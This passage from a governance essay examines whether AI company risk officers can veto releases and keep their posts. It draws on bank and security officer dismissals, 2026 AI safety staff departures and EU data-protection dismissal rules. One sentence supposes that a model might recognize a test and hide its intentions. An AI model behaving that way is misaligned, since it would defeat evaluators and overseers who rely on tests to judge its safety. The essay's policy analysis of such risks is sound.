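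Anthropic's framework would also require each company to name the corporate officer "primarily accountable" for implementing its safety framework, and to certify its compliance every year. It does not give that officer a veto. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, likewise combines a named officer with government power. Federal regulators would set minimum standards and examine companies directly. They could also order an emergency halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

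The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The secretary would have to find an imminent risk of a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Larkfield's attack code might shut down a hospital without meeting that definition, so the company's risk executive could not count on the secretary's support. The bill also revives an idea from New York's original proposal, an annual audit of whether senior safety staff have enough power.

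The US government has already intervened without a law of this kind. In June 2026 it ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model for the first time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) criticized the administration for using drastic powers without a coherent strategy. ARI wrote in August that officials were regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details of the new federal process were confidential. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry at the end of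 September, and that the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them.

A secret standard can stop a model, but it does little to help a risk officer inside the company, because she cannot warn her chief executive in advance that a model will fail a test if neither of them knows what the test contains.

### Whether outside approval would strengthen or replace the risk executive

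European medicines regulation is the best argument that outside approval would strengthen an AI risk executive. Regulators approve each medicine and inspect the factories, and the company's Qualified Person (QP) then holds it to what they approved. For some vaccines and blood products, a government laboratory also tests every batch, but the QP must still certify it. The regulator's decision gives the QP a standard to cite and makes it dangerous for the company to ignore the QP.

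Outside approval could also change the chief executive's calculation at Larkfield. Suppose again that launching on March 1 is worth $40 million more than accepting the risk executive's six-week delay. Suppose also that if he overrides her, a government evaluator has a 60% chance of finding the same fault and blocking the model for 12 weeks. If the model is blocked, Larkfield would launch six weeks later than if he had accepted her delay, which at the same rate would cost it $40 million. With a 40% chance of gaining $40 million and a 60% chance of losing that amount, Larkfield would lose an average of $8 million from the override, before counting her possible resignation or any lawsuit.

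If the evaluator can only publish its findings, Larkfield releases the model on March 1 whatever the evaluator finds. Suppose a bad report would cost Larkfield $15 million in lost contracts. The expected cost is $9 million, so the override is still worth $31 million before its other costs. OpenAI's proposal would therefore help the risk executive much less than a power to block would. But a power to block helps her only if the evaluator is likely enough to find the fault. In this example, if that chance fell below 50%, the chief executive would again gain by overriding her.

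The same incentives could lead Larkfield to rely on outside approval instead of her. Once the company needs a government evaluator's approval, the chief executive may care only about getting it. Her staff could spend their time preparing submissions, and if she raised a danger that the official tests did not cover, he could reply that the government would have stopped the model if it were unsafe. The valsartan recall shows how much approved tests can miss. Government evaluators would also compete with companies for the few people who can do this work.

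Another difficulty with Anthropic's proposal is that a company's own finding of significant risk could allow the agency to act against it. Larkfield's lawyers would then have a strong reason to review every sentence the risk executive wrote, and she might find it harder to write a blunt warning. The independent evaluator would reduce this problem, because an evaluator with access to the model could still find a danger that she left out of her report.

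Outside approval is more likely to strengthen the risk executive if the law gives her a specific job that the regulator relies on. A regulator could set a limit for attacks like those at Larkfield, specify how many attempts the testers must make, and require the accountable officer to certify each major model before release. If she refused, the company would have to notify the regulator, which could also repeat some of her tests. This would come close to the QP system when the dangers are ones that testers can count. But if a model might recognize a test and hide its intentions, she could honestly certify only that the company had run the required tests and that she knew of no result that contradicted them.

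## Whether officers can refuse and keep their posts

If a law required Larkfield's risk executive to certify each model, the company could still replace her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has a 20% chance of being removed each time she refuses to approve a release. Her chance of keeping her post would be 80% after one refusal, 64% after two and 33% after five. If she refused all three models Larkfield releases in a year, she would have about an even chance of finishing the year in her post.

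A risk officer who could be removed for refusing to approve a model might rarely refuse, even if she cared only about the public. Suppose she expects to prevent $100 million of harm in the coming years if she stays, while a less careful successor would prevent $40 million. Her removal would then lead to $60 million of additional harm, so a 20% chance of removal adds $12 million of expected harm. By this reasoning, she does more good by approving any model whose faults would cause less than $12 million of expected harm. If the chance of removal were 5%, that threshold would fall to $3 million. Concern for her own salary and shares would raise the threshold.

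An officer who believes the chief executive might dismiss her may approve a risk she would otherwise refuse, even if he never dismisses anyone. How serious a risk must be before she refuses also depends on who would replace her. If her successor would be just as careful, her removal wouldn't harm the public, and she could refuse freely.

The 20% figure is the weakest part of the example, since the risk surely varies with the officer and the dispute. As NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese objected unsuccessfully to the 2006 shuttle launch. Less than three years later he was the agency's acting administrator, though he had not pressed his objection.

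### Risk officers whom banks removed

Paul Moore ran regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. An executive with a background in sales took over the risk post. Another bank and taxpayers later rescued HBOS. In February 2009, Moore told a House of Commons committee that he had warned the board that HBOS was growing too fast and that its sales culture had outrun its controls. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator, resigned from that position within a day.

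HBOS maintained that Moore had lost his job in a reorganization. KPMG investigated his allegations for the bank and rejected them, but KPMG was also the bank's auditor, which Moore considered a conflict of interest. It is also unclear how far his warnings anticipated the collapse, because he was mainly worried about how staff sold products to ordinary customers, while the heaviest losses came from lending to companies. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the risk function had low status in the bank, and that successive risk directors lacked experience in risk and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. That expectation could have made a risk director timid even without a fear of dismissal.

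Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, resisted parts of its plan to invest more of its own money in commercial property and takeover loans. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman raised its overall risk limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. In September 2007 the firm moved Antoncic to a job in government relations and gave her post to its chief financial officer. Lehman failed a year later. Her removal came soon after her objections, but that does not prove they caused it. Valukas thought management's risk decisions were poor in hindsight but did not find grounds to sue senior officers over them.

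Michael Roseman was chief risk officer of the brokerage MF Global when Jon Corzine became chief executive in 2010 and began buying billions of dollars of bonds from weaker European governments. Roseman told Corzine and the directors that the firm might not have enough cash if lenders demanded more collateral against the bonds. The board approved larger limits on the bond holdings anyway. Roseman learned in January 2011 that the company was replacing him, and his successor reported to the chief operating officer. MF Global went bankrupt that October, after a loss of confidence and demands for cash much like those Roseman had described. In 2012, a House subcommittee blamed Corzine's decisions for the collapse. It is disputed whether Roseman lost his job because of his objections, since Corzine was rebuilding the firm as an investment bank and wanted people with that background.

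Roseman's case is evidence against relying on the board's consent to protect an officer. MF Global's directors had heard his warning and sided with Corzine, so they would probably have agreed to his removal.

In two of the three cases the successor had less experience in risk management, and in the third the successor reported to someone less senior. That fits the assumption that a less careful officer would replace the one at Larkfield. But official inquiries mostly examine companies that failed. They would not include an officer who was dismissed for opposing a trade that then made money, or one who stopped a bad trade and kept the job. The cases show that removal happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

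### How long security officers last

There are enough CISOs to survey. In 2020 Nominet, a British internet company, reported that the average CISO stayed 26 months, a figure that is still widely repeated. Surveys by IANS Research and Artico Search suggest lower turnover, with about 21% of CISOs changing jobs in 2022 and about 12% in 2023. If 12% left every year, the average stay would be more than eight years.

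Part of the gap may arise because some surveys ask serving CISOs how long they have been in post, which measures stays that have not ended. If every CISO stayed four years, the average answer would be two. Turnover also rises and falls with the job market, and few surveys separate CISOs who were pushed out from those who left for better pay.

Research on dismissal after a breach mostly concerns the chief information officer (CIO) rather than the CISO. In a 2019 article in the Journal of Information Systems, Rajiv Banker and Cecilia Feng found that a CIO was 72% more likely to leave after a breach caused by a deficiency in the company's systems, but found no such link for breaches caused by fraud or human error. Boards seem to distinguish, at least roughly, between failures an executive could have prevented and bad luck. After Equifax announced its breach in September 2017, its CIO and chief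 security officer left within about a week, and its chief executive left later that month.

An officer can therefore lose her job for approving something as well as for refusing. Suppose Larkfield's risk executive approves the model that writes attack code. If there is a 5% chance of an attack on a hospital, and an 80% chance that the company would dismiss her after one, approval carries a 4% risk to her job, compared with 20% for refusal. Fear of blame pushes her toward refusing, but in this example it's much too weak to outweigh the more immediate risk of being dismissed for refusing.

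### Whether personal liability helps

Courts can also punish officers for what they approve. In November 2016, ten days after Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, testified to the Federal Trade Commission about an earlier breach, hackers told the company they had taken data on what turned out to be 57 million riders and drivers. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data, and Uber did not tell the commission. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later and fired Sullivan. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. At the sentencing, the judge asked why prosecutors had not charged Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick,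 who had known about the payment.

Tim Brown led security at SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian intelligence used to break into customers' networks, including those of US agencies. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but allowed claims about a security statement on the company's website, which employees' internal messages appeared to contradict. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. SolarWinds kept Brown in his post throughout his two years as a defendant.

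Sullivan's crime was hiding a breach, and the surviving claims against Brown concerned what the company had told the public. Neither man faced charges for failing to prevent a breach. Liability for concealment or false statements could strengthen a risk executive's position. If the chief executive wanted her to tell a regulator that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time when her staff had measured 2%, she could reply that she might go to prison for it. The chief executive would find that harder to dismiss than a difference of opinion, and a successor would face the same risk.

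Such liability does not help her refuse a release that the company describes honestly. A broader rule that punished officers for failing to prevent harm would give her a reason to refuse, but it might leave only reckless or very well-insured people willing to take the job. In a 2024 survey of 1,600 CISOs by the security company Proofpoint, 66% were worried about personal liability, and 72% said they would not join an organization that did not insure them against it. Worry does not reliably predict who will leave, and insurance relieves much of it. The Uber case also suggests that naming one responsible officer is risky, because prosecutors may charge only that person when a more senior executive knew as much.

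### Dismissals at OpenAI

The nearest public example of an AI executive losing her job after opposing a product is Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI. The company fired her after she objected to an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by CNN (2026). OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The company said her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

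On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety. OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the attack on Hugging Face, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.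 Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI has a legitimate need to protect secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule for good motives. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI's remaining staff may not know either, and each has to guess how risky it is to object. The three researchers wrote to the company's safety oversight groups that the way it had communicated the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. If Larkfield's risk executive raised her estimate of that risk from 20% to 40% after seeing colleagues lose their jobs, the harm she would let pass under the earlier reasoning would double to $24 million, even if Larkfield had dismissed them for an unrelated reason.

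### People who resigned

The table lists some of the best-known departures of safety staff since 2024, along with that of Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models. Most of the others were specialists, not executives with a say in releases. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that could do most of what people can.

| Date | Person and company | Work | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
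| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Governance research | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AGI approached |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Head of alignment | Products had taken priority over safety |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Preparing for AGI | Wanted fewer limits on publishing; thought no lab was ready |
| November 2024 | Rosie Campbell, OpenAI | Preparing for AGI | Culture had changed; could do more from outside |
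| January 2025 (announced) | Steven Adler, OpenAI | Safety research | Considered the race to AGI a risky gamble |
| February 2026 (reported) | Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | Senior safety executive | Dismissed; reason disputed |
| August 2026 | Joe Benton, Anthropic | Safety research | Wanted to build independent checks |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Model training | Companies were gambling with people's lives |
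| October 2026 | Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI | Safety research | Dismissed; reason disputed |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, OpenAI | Safety reports | Too little care as launches sped up |

Leike's resignation is the clearest protest by someone with a senior post. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune's article on Adler's exit (2025) adds that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership. He then took a similar job at Anthropic, a competitor.

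Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His October 3 essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), argued that OpenAI looks for problems after a release and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hardworking. He wanted the layers of backup that nuclear plants use so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its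 research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and monitoring its models better.

If Robinson is right, a stronger risk executive would help less than defenders of a well-designed risk office expect. An officer with a veto can stop one launch, but she can't easily slow a company that plans its next launch before finishing the last. His criticism is also hard to test, because he objected to the general pace of work, and delaying a single release would not address that.

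Coxon was much less senior but attracted far more attention. His resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He had spent four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His departure was therefore a protest against the industry's direction and is weak evidence of whether Anthropic overrides its own risk staff. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher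 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger's reply suggests that open disagreement at Anthropic does not always end a career.

Benton's move looks more like an ordinary job change with a political purpose. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He was about to join METR, hoping to show that independent checks are possible. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) counted Brundage's exit as one more loss among long-serving safety researchers. He later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Departures like these may increase the number of qualified outside reviewers, a benefit that a count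 of resignations would miss.

Each exit may also make the next one more likely. Campbell cited a change in OpenAI's culture since important colleagues left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks (Fortune, August 2024).

### Comparison with ordinary turnover

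A dozen departures in two and a half years may not be unusual. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks technology workers, estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's staff and 80% of Anthropic's stayed at least two years, which means roughly 18% and 11% leave each year. If OpenAI had 100 safety staff and replaced everyone who left, it would lose about 45 in two and a half years at that rate, and the table lists ten. Among chief executives of large American companies, 10 to 13% leave in a typical year, including retirements.

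Robinson said that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. This is consistent with SignalFire's estimate, but hiring may explain much of his relative seniority. If a company grew from 400 people to 4,000 over that period, at most 10% of its staff would have been there as long as he had, even if nobody had left.

The numbers alone therefore do not show that safety staff flee AI companies or that the companies push them out. However, an unusual number of those who left said publicly that they thought their employer or its industry was dangerous. Others may have left for similar reasons and kept quiet, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it and could threaten to cancel shares they already owned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, at the risk of losing most of his family's wealth, and OpenAI dropped the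 practice after journalists reported it.

### Bengio's advice and the case for staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He granted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also quoted Coxon on the fatalism of former colleagues, who accepted that the race would happen and tried to make their part of it as safe as possible. Bengio invited readers to join organizations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He therefore has a stake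 in readers taking his advice, though he had warned about these risks for years before LawZero existed.

The main reply, which Halberstadt (2026) makes in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, is that plenty of talented engineers want these jobs, so a company would quickly fill a vacancy with someone equally skilled who did not care about catastrophic risk. How much harm Larkfield's risk executive should let pass depends on the same comparison with a successor. The comparison matters more for her than for most researchers, because a company has only one such post and its holder sees evidence that few others see.

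*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues more broadly against the view that careful companies should stop on their own and that worried employees should quit, whatever their role. Alexander calls this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the leading companies, provided they take alignment seriously, to pause together for as long as they stay ahead of less careful rivals, and to spend that time on research with very advanced models. He admits that this plan is dangerous. It would also need good alignment teams inside those companies, which would be hard to assemble if the most worried people had all left.

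Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that the plan is much the same as the openly nationalist case for racing. Under both, the people who consider themselves the good guys should build powerful AI first. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his argument, and he is disputing a strategy for companies more than a career choice. But his objection also matters to a risk executive, since if she stays because she thinks her company must keep its lead, she has accepted the reason her chief executive will give for overriding her.

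The political economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organization's failings tend to leave first, which removes the critics it most needs. He added that those who stay can become licensed doubters, whose colleagues expect their objections but don't act on them. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) suspects that people concerned with AI safety err toward staying close to the companies. Much of the field's money and prestige goes to people on good terms with those companies, and junior researchers hesitate to criticize firms that might hire them. An officer who concludes that she does more good by staying should probably distrust that conclusion a little, since her salary and shares also give her a reason to stay.

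Halberstadt suggests combining the two positions by setting red lines publicly before taking the job. In the earlier example of what an override costs Larkfield, a 10% chance of a public resignation that would cost $50 million added only $5 million. If the officer had announced on her first day that she would resign over any release that broke the company's own 1% limit, the chief executive might treat her resignation as certain. The expected cost would then rise to $50 million, more than the $40 million that launching on time is worth, without any new rule from the board. The threat would fail if the launch were worth $90 million. It would also weaken if the public grew used to such resignations, and Larkfield might prefer to hire someone who made no promises.

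The effect of the 2026 resignations is not yet known. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slowdown within about a week of Coxon's post, but the attack on Hugging Face could also explain those calls. OpenAI had already slowed its training in August, after the attack.

### Making an officer harder to dismiss

A board can require the chief executive to get its consent before dismissing the risk executive, and California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further for data protection officers, who check how an organization uses personal information. Public bodies must appoint one, as must companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale. Article 38 forbids an employer to tell the officer how to do the job, or to dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The officer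 reports directly to the highest level of management. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An employer can get around that protection by giving another reason for a dismissal. German law addresses this by allowing a company that must have a data protection officer to dismiss the officer only for a cause serious enough to justify immediate dismissal. The protection continues for a year after the officer gives up the role. In 2018 the engineering company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, who also led its legal team, because it was reorganizing and wanted to outsource the work. She sued, and in June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does, even against dismissals unrelated to their data protection work. Germany's Federal Labor Court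 then decided in her favor because a reorganization was not a serious enough cause. HBOS also gave a reorganization as the reason for Moore's departure.

In February 2023 the Court of Justice also limited this protection, ruling that national law must not keep an officer in the post who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest. The case concerned X-FAB Dresden, a chip manufacturer that had removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. An officer has such a conflict if their other duties include deciding why and how the organization uses personal data. That June the Federal Labor Court concluded that chairing the works council was incompatible with being data protection officer and that X-FAB could remove him. By similar reasoning, an AI company could protect its risk executive from dismissal only if she did not also direct the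 research she was judging.

EU institutions follow a stricter rule for their own data protection officers. They appoint each officer for three to five years and need the consent of an outside regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor, to dismiss one early. This rule would have helped Roseman more than requiring the consent of his own board.

The evidence on whether protection from dismissal makes officers more effective is indirect. Bamberger and Mulligan found that privacy officers had more influence in Germany than in France or Spain, which is consistent with protection helping, but American officers were also influential and had no comparable protection. A data protection officer also has no veto. The employer must listen to the officer but can go ahead anyway, so it may end up ignoring an adviser it can't dismiss.

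Protection from dismissal would put an officer with the power to refuse in a much stronger position. If a rule like Germany's cut the risk of removal at Larkfield from 20% to 5% per refusal, Larkfield's risk executive would have a 77% chance of keeping the post after five refusals instead of 33%. But Larkfield would also find it harder to replace an officer who refused too often or judged badly. An outside body that had to consent to a dismissal could hear both sides. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this for the Responsible Scaling Officer.
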